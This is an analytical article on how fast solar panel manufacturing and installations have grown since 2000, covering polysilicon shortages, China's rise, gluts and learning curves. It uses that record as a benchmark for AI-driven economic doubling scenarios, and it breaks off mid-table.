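# The growth of solar panel manufacturing as a benchmark for energy build-out after advanced AI

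## The question, and how solar growth is measured

Solar photovoltaic panels convert sunlight directly into electricity using a semiconductor, nearly always silicon. Solar has had the fastest large build-out of any energy technology on record. Since 2000, panel production and installation have grown by roughly 20 to 40 percent a year over most multi-year periods.

Some scenarios of the world after superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly every task), including AI 2027, assume much faster growth than that. In them, the industrial economy and its energy supply double about once a year, which is annual growth of 100 percent. How likely is that, given that solar panel manufacturing has grown 20 to 40 percent a year for a quarter century?

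Solar may have grown nearly as fast as is practical for an energy technology. It is a standardised, factory-made product with strong policy support and steeply falling prices, yet it has never doubled every year for long. Alternatively, its record may be weak evidence about the maximum growth rate, because for long periods the industry could have made far more panels than anyone would buy. Deciding between these readings requires specifying what grew, since "solar growth" can refer to at least five quantities, and their growth rates can differ by a factor of two in a single year.

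### Peak power, energy and capacity factor

Solar panels, which the trade calls modules, are rated by their peak power, which is their output in watts under standard conditions (strong sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre, with the cells at 25 °C). Masson, de l'Epine and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications*, give typical ratings of about 440 to 720 watts for 2024. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, or two million 500-watt modules, and a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts.

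Power is a rate, and energy is power multiplied by time. One gigawatt sustained for an hour yields one gigawatt-hour, and a thousand gigawatt-hours make one terawatt-hour (TWh). A solar panel's average output is far below its peak because of night, cloud and low sun. The ratio of average to peak output is called the capacity factor, and it is typically 10 to 25 percent for solar.

*Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (IEA PVPS, 2026), from the International Energy Agency's photovoltaics programme, estimates that the 2,974 GW of solar panels in place worldwide at the end of 2025 can produce 3,378 TWh of electricity a year. Running at peak for all 8,760 hours of the year, they would produce about 26,050 TWh, so their capacity factor is 13 percent and their average output is about 386 GW. These figures are on the high side because the estimate assumes close to optimal siting. *Global PV Additions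 Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026*, from the trade outlet PVTIME, reports 2,778 TWh of generation in 2025, which implies a capacity factor of about 12 percent for the average capacity in place during that year.

A constant capacity factor does not affect growth rates, but it matters a great deal for how much energy an economy receives, because each gigawatt of new panels adds only about an eighth of a gigawatt of average output.

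### From quartz to module

Crystalline silicon accounts for more than 98 percent of cell production, and IEA's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022) describes how manufacturers make it into panels. They first heat quartz with coal, charcoal and woodchips in a furnace to produce silicon a little over 98 percent pure. Chemical plants turn this silicon into a gas and then back into a solid, called polysilicon, with impurities of one part in a million or less. Manufacturers then melt the polysilicon, usually draw it into a single large crystal, called an ingot, and saw the ingot into wafers as thin as 0.13 millimetres. Cell makers texture the wafer, add traces of other elements, coat it against reflection and print silver contacts on it. Finally, module assemblers connect the cells, seal them in plastic behind glass, and fit a frame and a junction box.

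The industry measures all four stages in gigawatts, including polysilicon, whose output is weighed in tonnes. It converts tonnes to gigawatts by dividing by the silicon needed per watt, which Masson and colleagues put at about 2 grams in 2024. World polysilicon plants could make 3.25 million tonnes a year at that time, or 1,625 GW. At the 5.6 grams per watt of 2015, the same plants would have counted as only 580 GW. So part of the recorded growth in factory capacity came from thinner wafers and better cells rather than new plants.

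Nameplate capacity is what a factory could make in a year if it ran fully, and utilisation is the share of it in actual use. For 2024 Masson and colleagues give the following output and nameplate capacity, from which the utilisation follows:

| Stage | Output, GW | Nameplate capacity, GW a year | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 950 | 1,625 | 58% |
| Wafers | 804 | 1,395 | 58% |
| Cells | 753 | 1,427 | 53% |
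| Modules | 726 | 1,405 | 52% |

The share of the industry that stood idle was probably smaller than the nearly 50 percent these numbers suggest, because they use year-end nameplate capacity, which counts a factory that opened in November as if it had run all year. Wafer capacity grew by 43 percent during 2024. If it grew steadily, average capacity for the year was about 1,185 GW and utilisation was nearer 68 percent. The IEA therefore separates year-end nameplate capacity from the capacity available during the year, after allowing for maintenance and the months a new plant needs to reach full output.

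Jäger-Waldau (2026) notes in *Snapshot of photovoltaics* that a non-negligible part of world capacity consists of older lines, built for other wafer sizes and lower efficiencies, that very likely can no longer compete. He judges that capacity would still far exceed the size of the market without them. This is usually called overcapacity, meaning that factories can make more than buyers will take at prices that cover cost.

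Utilisation also means somewhat different things at different stages of the supply chain. Module assembly needs little capital or know-how, so companies in many countries have opened lines, and IEA found the lowest utilisation there. New polysilicon plants are slow to reach full output. At the end of 2021 the world had at least twice the wafer, cell and module capacity that demand required, but polysilicon was scarce. The stage that can produce the least limits the whole industry's output, so a large nameplate figure for modules may not show how much the industry can deliver.

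### The five quantities

Solar growth can mean growth in any of five quantities: factory capacity, annual production, annual additions (the peak power of all panels installed in one year), the fleet (the peak power of all panels installed so far and still working) and the electricity that the fleet generates. The first four rows below come from Masson and colleagues, and the electricity row comes from *Renewable energy highlights* (2026), published by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA).

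| Quantity | 2024 | Growth over 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory capacity (wafers) | 1,395 GW a year | 43% |
| Production (modules) | 726 GW | 19% |
| Annual additions | 601 GW | 29% |
| Fleet | 2,261 GW | 36% |
| Electricity generated | 2,106 TWh | 29% |

Factories made 125 GW more modules than were counted as new installations. Some of the extra modules sat in warehouses or on ships, some replaced older panels, and some went onto roofs but have not been counted. Annual electricity output tends to lag installed capacity when capacity is growing fast, because a panel installed in autumn adds only a few weeks of output that year.

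Annual additions and fleet size are the two measures that cause the most confusion. Suppose the fleet is 1,000 GW at the start of a year, and installers added 260 GW the year before. If they add 300 GW this year, additions grow by 15 percent, because they are compared with last year's 260 GW. The fleet grows by 30 percent, because the same 300 GW is compared with the 1,000 GW already installed.

The gap cannot last. If additions keep growing by 15 percent, next year's are 345 GW on a fleet of 1,300, or 27 percent, and the year after that the fleet grows by 24 percent. In general, if the fleet grew by a fraction r this year and additions grow by a fraction a from now on, then, leaving retirements aside, the fleet grows next year by

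r(1 + a) / (1 + r),

and repeating the step brings r ever closer to a. Fast growth of the fleet is partly an echo of earlier growth in additions. It can carry on for years after the factories have stopped expanding.

The real figures for 2025 are close to the invented ones. IEA PVPS reports that additions rose 16 percent and the fleet grew about 31 percent, from 2,276 to 2,974 GW. These two growth rates are easy to confuse. IRENA's *Renewable capacity highlights* (2026) reported that solar capacity "increased by 511 GW (+27.2%)", where the percentage is the fleet's growth. A trade press article, TaiyangNews' *IRENA: Global Solar PV Additions Exceeded 510 GW In 2025*, presented the 27.2 percent as growth in installations. The same article gives 452 GW for the previous year, so installations had grown by about 13 percent.

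The opposite error is also possible. In 2023 the fleet grew by 39 percent, while annual additions rose by 93 percent according to IEA PVPS. Someone looking for a precedent for yearly doubling could mistakenly cite the growth in additions.

Over longer periods the measures give similar growth rates. From 2014 to 2025 production grew by an average of 29.6 percent a year, according to Jäger-Waldau. The IEA PVPS series imply just under 30 percent for additions over the same eleven years and 29 percent for the fleet. Multi-year averages are therefore the safer basis for comparison with a whole economy, where the fleet corresponds roughly to the capital stock and additions to investment. In steady growth both rise at the same rate. A fleet that doubles every year has to add as much each year as it accumulated in all previous years.

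### Doubling time

A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^T times as large after T years. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Continuous rate, per year | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 years | 0.18 | 6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 0.26 | 14 |
| 40% | 2.1 years | 0.34 | 29 |
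| 100% | 1 year | 0.69 | 1,024 |

The third column is included because most growth models treat growth as continuous. In such a model, a stock K grows at every instant in proportion to its size, dK/dt = rK, so K(t) = K(0)e^(rt). The stock doubles when rt = ln 2, which is about 0.69. A continuous rate of 0.69 per year is therefore equivalent to an annual growth rate of 100 percent. At a continuous rate of 1.0 per year, the stock doubles faster, about every eight months.

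The continuous rate is also fairer for comparing speeds. On that scale, doubling every year is about twice as fast as solar growth of 40 percent a year, the top of solar's usual range, whereas the annual percentages of 100 and 40 suggest a ratio of 2.5. Doubling is 2.6 times as fast as solar growth of 30 percent and nearly four times as fast as growth of 20 percent. Compounding turns these ratios into large differences in size. If an economy that doubles every year and an industry that grows 30 percent a year start at the same size, the economy is over 70 times as large as the industry after ten years.

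### Why the totals differ

Published totals for solar capacity added in the same year can differ by more than 100 GW. For 2022, pv magazine reported figures from 192 to 268 GW, and IEA PVPS settled on about 240 GW. For 2024, TaiyangNews' *Wide Variance In 2024 Global Solar PV Installation Numbers* found a range from 452 to 599 GW. For 2025, IRENA's March release gives 511 GW, SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026) gives 664 GW, and IEA PVPS gives 698 GW.

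Most of this comes from what the organisations choose to measure. Panels produce direct current (DC), and an inverter converts it to the alternating current (AC) of the grid. One can rate a solar plant by its panels or by its inverters, and developers now routinely install more panel power than inverter power, because panels are cheap and grid connections are scarce. According to IEA PVPS, most large plants of recent years have a DC to AC ratio between about 1.1 and 1.5, and some with batteries exceed 1.7. One Indian project has 700 megawatts of panels behind 390 megawatts of AC capacity, so an AC statistic includes little more than half of the panel capacity that factories supplied.

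IRENA's figures largely follow the AC convention, while IEA PVPS and SolarPower Europe count in DC. For China's new solar in 2025, IRENA reports 315 GW and IEA PVPS as much as 415 GW, a ratio of 1.3. China accounts for over half of the difference between the two organizations' world totals. The DC figure is partly an estimate, since 65 GW of it rests on assumptions about the DC-to-AC ratio in Chinese plants.

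NLR, a US national laboratory, notes in its guidance on solar costs that the capacity factor also depends on the convention used. Suppose a plant has 130 megawatts of panels and 100 megawatts of inverters and delivers 228 gigawatt-hours a year. Its capacity factor is 20 percent using the DC rating of the panels and 26 percent using the AC rating of the inverters. Multiplying a fleet's DC capacity by an AC capacity factor would overstate its electricity output by nearly a third. The DC figure is better suited to questions about manufacturing because it is the capacity of the panels themselves.

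Official statistics miss some installations. IEA PVPS adds about 25 GW for 2025 to cover probable unreported volumes outside China, inferred partly from customs data on imported modules. The gap may be wide in Africa. Jäger-Waldau cites over 18 GW of module imports there in 2025, compared with 9.2 GW of recorded new solar in the sub-Saharan countries, and thinks a considerable amount of the imports went into small systems that nobody has counted. Some of the modules may instead be in storage.

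Timing and retirement account for the rest. According to Our World in Data's *Total solar capacity* (2026), IRENA's data for most countries cover only capacity installed and connected by the end of the calendar year, so a finished plant still waiting for its grid connection counts toward the next year. Countries also differ in whether they subtract dismantled panels from their totals, and many do not track them consistently. IRENA revises its figures for several months, and by July it had raised its figure for 2025 from 511 to 514 GW.

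These disagreements affect growth rates much less than levels. The IEA PVPS total for 2025 is 37 percent above IRENA's, a gap equal to about fourteen months of growth at 30 percent a year. Yet additions grew over 2024 by 16 percent on one count and 13 percent on the other, and by 12 percent on SolarPower Europe's. AC series do understate growth a little, because the number of panels per inverter has been rising. Between 2022 and 2025, additions grew by about 39 percent a year on IRENA's figures and 43 percent on those of IEA PVPS, which correspond to doubling times of 2.1 and 1.9 years.

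## 2000 to 2008: subsidised demand and the polysilicon shortage

World production of solar cells grew from 277 megawatts (MW, thousandths of a gigawatt) in 2000 to 6,941 MW in 2008. The 2000 total is less than three hours' output at the 2025 rate, which Jäger-Waldau puts at 878 GW a year. The yearly figures below come from Earth Policy Institute's *Plan B 4.0* (2009), which takes production from the trade newsletter PV News and additions from the European Photovoltaic Industry Association.

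| Year | Production, MW | Growth | Annual additions, MW | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 277 | 38% | 278 | 41% |
| 2001 | 371 | 34% | 334 | 20% |
| 2002 | 542 | 46% | 439 | 31% |
| 2003 | 749 | 38% | 594 | 35% |
| 2004 | 1,199 | 60% | 1,052 | 77% |
| 2005 | 1,782 | 49% | 1,321 | 26% |
| 2006 | 2,459 | 38% | 1,603 | 21% |
| 2007 | 3,715 | 51% | 2,392 | 49% |
| 2008 | 6,941 | 87% | 5,559 | 132% |

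From 2000 to 2008, production grew by an average of 50 percent a year and additions by 45 percent, or doubling times of 1.7 and 1.9 years. Both rates are above solar's usual range, but much of the excess comes from 2008. Up to 2007, additions grew by an average of 36 percent a year. Total installed capacity grew more steadily, from 1.4 to 14.7 GW, or 34 percent a year. Later counts are somewhat higher, but show almost the same growth for 2008. The Earth Policy Institute's *The Great Transition*, for example, gives 7,733 MW of production for that year.

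Japan made about half of the world's cells until 2004, and the United States was a distant second in 2000. By 2008 China led with 1,848 MW, followed by Germany (1,331), Japan (1,224), Taiwan (854) and the United States (412).

### Guaranteed buyers

Solar electricity cost far more than grid power in these years, so nearly all demand depended on government support. Japan's government paid part of the price of home rooftop systems from 1994 to 2005. The country installed 112 MW in 2000, 40 percent of the world total, and 290 MW in 2005. Installations fell to 210 MW in 2007, two years after the grants ended.

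Germany chose a feed-in tariff. Its Renewable Energy Law of 2000 obliged grid companies to buy solar electricity at a fixed price per kilowatt-hour for 20 years and to spread the cost over electricity bills. The Green Party had used its place in the governing coalition to demand such support, according to Scientific American's *Why solar power is taking over the world* (2026). The owner of a solar roof knows the income in advance and can borrow against it. Unless the law also caps the quantity, anyone who can install panels for less than they will earn from the tariff has a reason to buy them.

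Germany raised the tariff in January 2004, and its annual additions rose from 150 to 600 MW that year. World additions rose by 458 MW, so Germany accounted for nearly all of the increase.

Spain had an even sharper boom. Its generous tariff was open only to systems finished by 28 September 2008, after which a revised scheme limited support to 500 MW a year. Developers rushed to meet the deadline, and Spanish additions jumped from 560 MW in 2007 to 2,511 MW in 2008. Without Spain, world additions would have grown by 66 percent in 2008 instead of 132 percent. The deadline also pulled purchases forward, and Spain added only about 60 MW in 2009.

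### Purifying silicon

Most panels of the period needed polysilicon, and most polysilicon plants used the Siemens process, which the German companies Siemens and Wacker developed in the 1950s for the chip industry. The process converts furnace silicon into a liquid compound so that distillation can remove impurities such as iron, aluminium and boron, which are hard to remove from a solid.

Sun & Wind Energy (2005), a trade magazine, describes the steps. The plant grinds the silicon and reacts it with hydrogen chloride, at about 300 °C, to make trichlorosilane:

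Si + 3HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂

Trichlorosilane boils at only 32 °C, and distillation columns the size of a house separate it from the compounds that hold the impurities. Operators then feed the purified vapour, mixed with hydrogen, into a bell-shaped reactor, where an electric current keeps thin rods of pure silicon at about 1,100 °C. At this temperature the reaction runs the other way, and silicon settles on the rods:

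SiHCl₃ + H₂ → Si + 3HCl

The rods start about a centimetre thick and take several days to reach 15 to 20 centimetres. Operators then stop the reactor, lift off the bell and break the rods into chunks. Meanwhile the plant recovers the exhaust gases. Jan Maurits, a plant designer writing in Photovoltaics International in 2011, calculated that making a kilogram of polysilicon takes 6 kilograms of trichlorosilane with good recovery and 20 without it.

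Keeping the rods hot takes about 60 percent of the electricity. *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025), a study for Wacker, gives 54.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram for solar-grade material in 2024. Its figure for 2002, about 100, is an estimate made by extending a later trend backwards. This is probably too low, since Maurits's range for whole plants in 2011 was still 90 to over 140. The amount of silicon per watt of panel fell even faster than the electricity per kilogram. At 13 grams per watt in 2004 and 100 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the polysilicon for one watt of panel took 1.3 kilowatt-hours. At 2 grams per watt and 54.5 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, it takes 0.11 kilowatt-hours.

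Most of these projects cost roughly $80,000 to $120,000 per tonne of annual capacity. Wacker planned in 2006 to spend $382 million on 4,500 tonnes of extra annual capacity, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Solar Photovoltaic Industry Drives Wacker's Polysilicon Expansion Plans* (2006). VentureBeat reported that the American producer Hemlock, then the largest in the world, budgeted $1.2 billion for a site in Tennessee with an initial capacity of just over 10,000 tonnes a year. Solar cells used 10 grams of polysilicon per watt in 2006, so a plant costing about $1 billion could supply 1 GW of cells a year, when the whole world was installing 1.6 GW.

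Polysilicon plants were also slow to build. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Price Trend* (2025) says existing producers needed 18 to 24 months to expand, and Silicon Valley Watcher reported that a new plant took three years. In a Greentech Media interview during the shortage, analyst Jesse Pichel compared the plants to "little oil refineries".

### From surplus to shortage

Until the late 1990s, solar manufacturers got almost all their silicon from material the chip industry had rejected. According to Sun & Wind Energy, the solar industry's silicon use rose from 2,300 tonnes in 1998 to 10,600 in 2004, while the supply of this scrap rose only from 2,100 to 2,600. Polysilicon producers supplied the rest from plants that had been built for the chip industry and were partly idle after a slump in that business, so solar's growth in the early 2000s depended on their spare capacity.

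The spare capacity ran out in 2004, when German solar demand rose sharply and chip production recovered. A 1999 study for the European Commission had predicted a shortage around 2005, but neither polysilicon producers nor solar manufacturers had prepared for one. The producers had invested heavily before a chip downturn in 1998 and did not want to expand again without firm orders. The solar manufacturers preferred to buy on the spot market (for immediate delivery, at the day's price). When Wacker announced in 2003 that it would expand production for solar customers, too few of them signed up.

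Bernreuter Research puts the average spot price of polysilicon at $28 per kilogram in 2003, $115 in 2005 and $330 in 2007. The price peaked at $475 in March 2008, 17 times the 2003 level.

Most silicon was sold under contracts at prices well below the spot price, though how far below is unclear. pv magazine's *What's next for polysilicon?* reports that the contract price rose from $40 per kilogram in 2004 to more than $200 by 2008. *The Great Si Crisis in 2007*, a Kiel University course page, gives an average price of about $70 in May 2008. Both may be right if the higher figure describes new contracts and the lower one includes contracts signed years earlier. The spot price was certainly higher than the average price manufacturers paid. At $475 per kilogram and 8.5 grams per watt, silicon alone would have cost $4 per watt, nearly the price of a finished module in 2006.

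Feed-in tariffs help explain how prices could rise so high. The tariff determined how much a buyer could afford to pay for a panel, and whoever controlled the scarce polysilicon could collect much of the difference between that amount and the cost of making the panel. Peter Fath, a consultant quoted in Sun & Wind Energy's *Full steam ahead* (2006), estimated that manufacturers could sell modules at a reasonable profit for €2.40 to €2.50 per watt. The actual price was €3.40. Panel prices had fallen for about 40 years, and The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008) blamed the shortage for abruptly halting the decline.

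### How manufacturers kept growing

The quickest remedy was to use less silicon. Manufacturers cut the usual wafer thickness from 330 micrometres in 2004 to between 210 and 240 in 2006, and silicon use fell from 13 to 10 grams per watt. The same tonnage of polysilicon could therefore produce 30 percent more output.

Other companies avoided polysilicon by making thin-film panels, in which a very thin layer of semiconductor coats a sheet of glass or metal. Thin-film production more than doubled in 2007, from 181 to 400 MW, according to figures from the consultancy Solarbuzz, republished by Evo Energy (2008). First Solar, an American thin-film company, was the world's third-largest producer in 2008, with 503 MW. Solar manufacturers also found more scrap silicon, nearly 4,000 tonnes in 2007, up from 2,500 in 2006.

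Customers had to share the risk of building new polysilicon plants. From 2005, solar companies signed contracts of up to ten years and paid part of the price in advance. Hoku, a small fuel-cell company in Hawaii, planned to finance a $250 million polysilicon plant with loans and customer prepayments. By mid-2006, existing producers and newcomers had announced enough projects to raise world polysilicon capacity from 31,900 tonnes at the end of 2005 to about 120,000 at the end of 2010.

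High prices did much less to bring new technology into use. In 2006, Sun & Wind Energy listed sixteen alternatives to the standard Siemens process, including reactors that grow silicon as granules and several ways of cleaning furnace silicon without turning it into a gas. Nearly all of them failed commercially. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Production Processes* notes that the Siemens process's share of production fell below 90 percent only once after 2004, in 2008. Even when silicon sold for more than ten times its old price, companies could expand faster by copying the Siemens process, which was slow and costly but well understood, than by developing a better one.

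### The first Chinese manufacturers

China's cell production rose from 13 MW in 2003 to 1,848 MW in 2008, more than doubling every year. Suntech, which the Australian-trained researcher Shi Zhengrong founded in Wuxi in 2001, made 550 MW in 2008 and ranked second in the world behind Germany's Q-Cells, according to Evwind's *PV Status Report 2009* (2009).

Companies like Suntech could start quickly because they could buy machines from foreign suppliers instead of developing their own production lines. Most of their customers were also abroad. China installed only 25 MW in 2006 and exported more than 90 percent of its production, according to Earth Policy Institute's *Solar Cell Production Jumps 50 Percent in 2007*.

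Most of their silicon also had to come from abroad. Chinese polysilicon plants had a capacity of about 400 tonnes in 2006, enough for 40 MW of cells in a year when the country made 342 MW. Their polysilicon was poor, and the head of one Swiss wafer company told Sun & Wind Energy it was unusable. At least half a dozen Chinese companies, including Suntech, were planning much larger plants. They bought the key reactors from the United States, Germany and Italy, although the magazine's Chinese source had doubted that they would obtain Western technology.

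This is a real case of production doubling yearly for five years, but the conditions were unusually favourable. China began with under 2 percent of world production and could draw on machinery, silicon and customers from a much larger industry elsewhere, which a whole industry or a whole economy could not do. Some of China's growth probably displaced production by competitors, since Chinese manufacturers were willing to pay very high prices for silicon rather than leave their factories idle. Japan's production did not grow between 2006 and 2007.

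### Did polysilicon set the pace?

If polysilicon was the bottleneck, the available supply should predict how many cells the world made. In mid-2006, Sun & Wind Energy divided the expected silicon supply by the expected use per watt and estimated that the world could make at most 1,900 MW of silicon cells in 2006 and 3,250 MW in 2007. Solarbuzz's production figures, excluding thin film, are 2,023 and 3,036 MW, within 7 percent of the estimates in both years. The PV News figures fit less well, putting 2006 production about 20 percent above the estimated maximum. For 2008, the announced polysilicon plants implied up to 7,900 MW, and the world made 6,941 MW, including thin film. Knowing in 2006 which polysilicon plants were planned, a forecaster could have made a decent estimate of solar production two years ahead.

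Polysilicon production, the slowest stage to expand, limited the tonnes of silicon fairly strictly but the watts of solar capacity only loosely. Growth in additions fell from 77 percent in 2004 to 26 and then 21 percent as the shortage worsened, though 2004 was an exceptional year. Production growth never fell below 38 percent, the same rate as in 2003, when silicon was cheap. In 2007 cell production rose by 51 percent while polysilicon output rose by only 30 percent, partly because manufacturers used thinner wafers, scrap silicon and thin film. The time needed to build polysilicon plants mattered most for when growth could speed up again. Producers signed the first big contracts in 2005, and large new volumes arrived in 2008.

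The growth lost to the shortage is harder to estimate. Wieland Koornstra, who ran a Dutch solar company, argued in 2006 that supply to the final market was only 10 percent short and that surplus cell factories in China were inflating the demand for silicon. Greentech Media, by contrast, reported that the shortage had kept solar growth far below demand. Koornstra's estimate is probably a minimum, because it assumes the high panel prices of the time. Many more people would have wanted panels at Fath's €2.40 per watt.

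Long construction times are a bigger problem the faster an industry grows. To grow by 30 percent a year with plants that take two years to build, an industry must always have capacity under construction equal to 69 percent of what it already has (1.3² − 1). To double every year, it needs three times its existing capacity under construction (2² − 1), and seven times if plants take three years (2³ − 1). Investors would have to pay for all of this capacity before the demand for it existed.

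The end of 2008 showed why they might hesitate. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in mid-September, and credit for large solar projects began to shrink. Spain's deadline passed two weeks later, on 28 September, removing about 2 GW of annual demand. The spot price of polysilicon fell from about $375 per kilogram in August to $165 in December, while many of the plants ordered during the shortage were still unfinished.

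## 2009 to 2020: China's rise, the first glut and falling costs

World module production grew from 7 GW in 2008 to 179 GW in 2020, an average of 31 percent a year, but growth was very uneven. Each growth rate in the table is the yearly average since the row above. Production and factory capacity come from IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2022* (2022), and additions for 2020 come from IEA PVPS's *Trends in PV applications 2021* (2021). The 2008 additions come from the Earth Policy Institute, and the other three figures for additions are approximate.

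| Year | Module production, GW | Growth | Module factory capacity, GW a year | Growth | Annual additions, GW | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7.1 | | 12.7 | | 5.6 | |
| 2011 | 36.6 | 73% | 52.0 | 60% | 30 | 75% |
| 2014 | 46.0 | 8% | 67.3 | 9% | 40 | 10% |
| 2017 | 105.1 | 32% | 154.9 | 32% | 100 | 36% |
| 2020 | 179.5 | 20% | 326.7 | 28% | 145 | 13% |

From 2008 to 2011 production doubled about every 15 months, and in 2010 alone it grew by 90 percent. Manufacturing capacity rose fourfold over those three years, and some of the growth in production came from running existing factories harder, as utilisation rose from 56 to 70 percent. From 2011 to 2020 production growth slowed to 19 percent a year. Total installed solar capacity grew by about 39 percent a year from 2008 to 2020, from 14.7 GW to the roughly 750 GW given in SolarPower Europe's *Global Market Outlook for Solar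 2021-2025* (2021).

China's output grew faster than the world's. The IEA puts China's share of module production at about 50 percent in 2010 and 70 percent in 2021, while IEA PVPS gives 75 percent for 2021. These shares imply that China produced about 11 GW in 2010 and 170 to 180 GW in 2021, growing 28 to 29 percent a year, compared with 25 percent for the world. China's share of wafer capacity rose from 80 to 97 percent, and its wafer capacity reached about 350 GW a year.

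Installations within China grew faster still, from about 0.5 GW in 2010 to 11 GW in 2014 and 53 GW in 2017, nearly doubling each year on average. However, they started from almost nothing, and the factories already existed. In 2010 China made about twenty times as many modules as it installed.

### How China built its lead

The Chinese government included solar manufacturing in its five-year plan for 2001 to 2005. It initially supported factories rather than domestic buyers, because manufacturers could sell to Europe. According to the IEA, from 2004 solar companies could get preferential loans, provinces offered grants and cheap or free land, and polysilicon and ingot plants paid reduced electricity prices. After the 2008 financial crisis, the state-owned China Development Bank provided low-cost finance for provincial recovery packages that targeted several industries, including solar manufacturing.

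Cheap credit let companies build factories well before they had customers for the output. The sums invested were small relative to what they bought. The IEA estimates that the world had invested almost $100 billion in solar factories by 2021, including over $50 billion by China after 2011, ten times as much as Europe.

China also replaced foreign machinery. The government first subsidised imports of manufacturing equipment, then ended the subsidies after a few years because Chinese companies had developed their own machines. In 2008 the ten largest equipment makers, all in Germany, the United States, Switzerland or Japan, had almost 90 percent of the world market. By 2021 the ten largest were all Chinese. More than 700 Chinese firms made solar equipment by 2020, nearly four times as many as in 2007, so a company that wanted a new production line no longer had to wait for a few foreign suppliers.

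Suppliers and customers clustered together. Suntech and Trina Solar, two of the largest module makers, were headquartered in neighbouring cities in Jiangsu province, and China became the main producer of the glass, plastic sheets and junction boxes used in modules. Many companies also combined several manufacturing stages. The IEA found that these integrated companies were consistently the most profitable after 2014, because profits at one stage could offset losses at another.

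China took longer to develop its polysilicon industry and still imported around 75 percent of its supply in 2007. State loans, cheap power and duties on American and Korean polysilicon helped Chinese producers increase their capacity sevenfold between 2009 and 2014, and the imported share fell to 40 percent.

China's domestic demand came last. The Golden Sun programme of 2009 gave grants for 650 MW of installations. In 2011, when modules had become much cheaper and European demand was weakening, China introduced a national feed-in tariff with 20-year contracts. China accounted for 12 percent of world installations in 2012 and almost 45 percent in 2016.

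### The glut of 2011 to 2013

Module makers had expanded expecting the European market to keep growing, but Germany cut its feed-in tariff and several other countries followed Spain in abruptly halting their solar booms. World production grew by 71 percent in 2011 but did not grow in 2012. Module spot prices fell by more than half between early 2011 and the end of 2012.

Many manufacturers had financed their expansion with debt and could not survive at these prices. Solyndra in the United States failed in 2011 and Germany's Q-Cells in 2012. Suntech, the world's largest module maker in 2011, defaulted on $541 million of bonds in March 2013, and its main subsidiary in Wuxi entered insolvency proceedings a few days later. Shunfeng, another Chinese company, bought the subsidiary and kept its factories running. Suntech's shareholders and creditors lost heavily, but much of the capacity stayed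 in use, which is one reason bankruptcies did not end the glut quickly.

American and European manufacturers blamed Chinese subsidies and sales below cost. The United States imposed duties on Chinese cells in late 2012, at combined rates of roughly 24 to 36 percent for the major exporters. In 2013 the European Union and China agreed on a minimum import price, initially €0.56 per watt, and a limit on volume. The duties redirected production more than they reduced it. According to the IEA, Chinese companies built most of the new cell and module plants in Southeast Asia, mainly to avoid American tariffs. Solar manufacturing employment in Europe and the United States still fell by over 20 percent between 2011 and 2014.

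Demand took about four years to catch up with the module capacity that existed at the end of 2011. Factories could then make 52 GW of modules a year, and world production first exceeded that in 2015. By then, demand created by China's feed-in tariff and a generous Japanese one had replaced much of what was lost in Europe. The polysilicon surplus lasted longer because Chinese producers kept building. Polysilicon prices fell 70 percent between 2010 and 2015, driving many producers out of the market, and supply did not become tight again until the second half of 2020.

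Utilisation is a poor guide to how severe the glut was. Module factories ran at 63 percent of capacity in 2012, higher than in 2010, when the industry was booming. In the IEA PVPS series, annual utilisation never exceeded 74 percent from 1993 to 2020, partly because the totals include old and idle lines. Indebted companies went bankrupt when prices fell below what they needed to repay their loans.

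### The subsidy cut of May 2018

China paid its feed-in tariff partly from a surcharge on electricity bills. The surcharge did not keep up with installations, and by 2018 the subsidy fund owed more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion). On 31 May 2018, with almost no warning to the industry, the government stopped approving new subsidised solar farms for the year, limited subsidised smaller systems to 10 GW, and cut the tariff.

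Chinese installations fell from 53 GW in 2017 to 44 GW in 2018 and 30 GW in 2019. Module prices dropped by more than a quarter within months, and buyers in other countries took most of the output. World production growth slowed from 35 percent in 2017 to 10 percent in 2018, then rose to 21 percent in 2019. The industry recovered faster than it had after the 2011 shock, probably because solar was now cheap enough for a further price cut to attract buyers in many countries.

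In both episodes, growth slowed because governments changed what they would pay for. Factories had spare capacity, so the growth rates after 2011 mostly reflect demand. Manufacturers responded to the uncertainty by expanding more slowly, and module capacity grew by just 4 percent in 2013. Confidence had returned by 2020, when capacity grew by 49 percent at the start of an expansion that led to a much larger glut.

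### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubled. Analysts now apply the same relationship to the cost of many products:

cost = a × Q^(−b)

Q is cumulative production, a is the cost when Q equals 1, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. When Q doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^(−b). The learning rate, the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b).

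Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, cite a learning rate of about 20 percent for solar modules since the 1970s. This means 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is 0.32. They estimate that a module cost $1.08 per watt to make in 2012, in 2015 dollars, when cumulative production was about 124 GW. The cost at a cumulative total of 1 GW, a, is therefore $1.08 × 124^0.32, or about $5.10 per watt.

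The formula fits the preceding decade well but is much less accurate afterwards. For 2001, when the world had installed about 1.7 GW, it gives $4.30 per watt, close to the $4.08 that Kavlak and colleagues estimate. By the end of 2020, cumulative production had reached about 890 GW, another 2.8 doublings, which implies a cost of $0.57 per watt, but IEA PVPS puts the average spot price of a typical monocrystalline module in January 2021 at $0.19.

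One can estimate the learning rate for shorter periods from the IEA's prices for 2005 and 2011, the January 2021 spot price, and cumulative production in the IEA PVPS series:

| Period | Price per watt | Cumulative production, GW | Doublings | Implied learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
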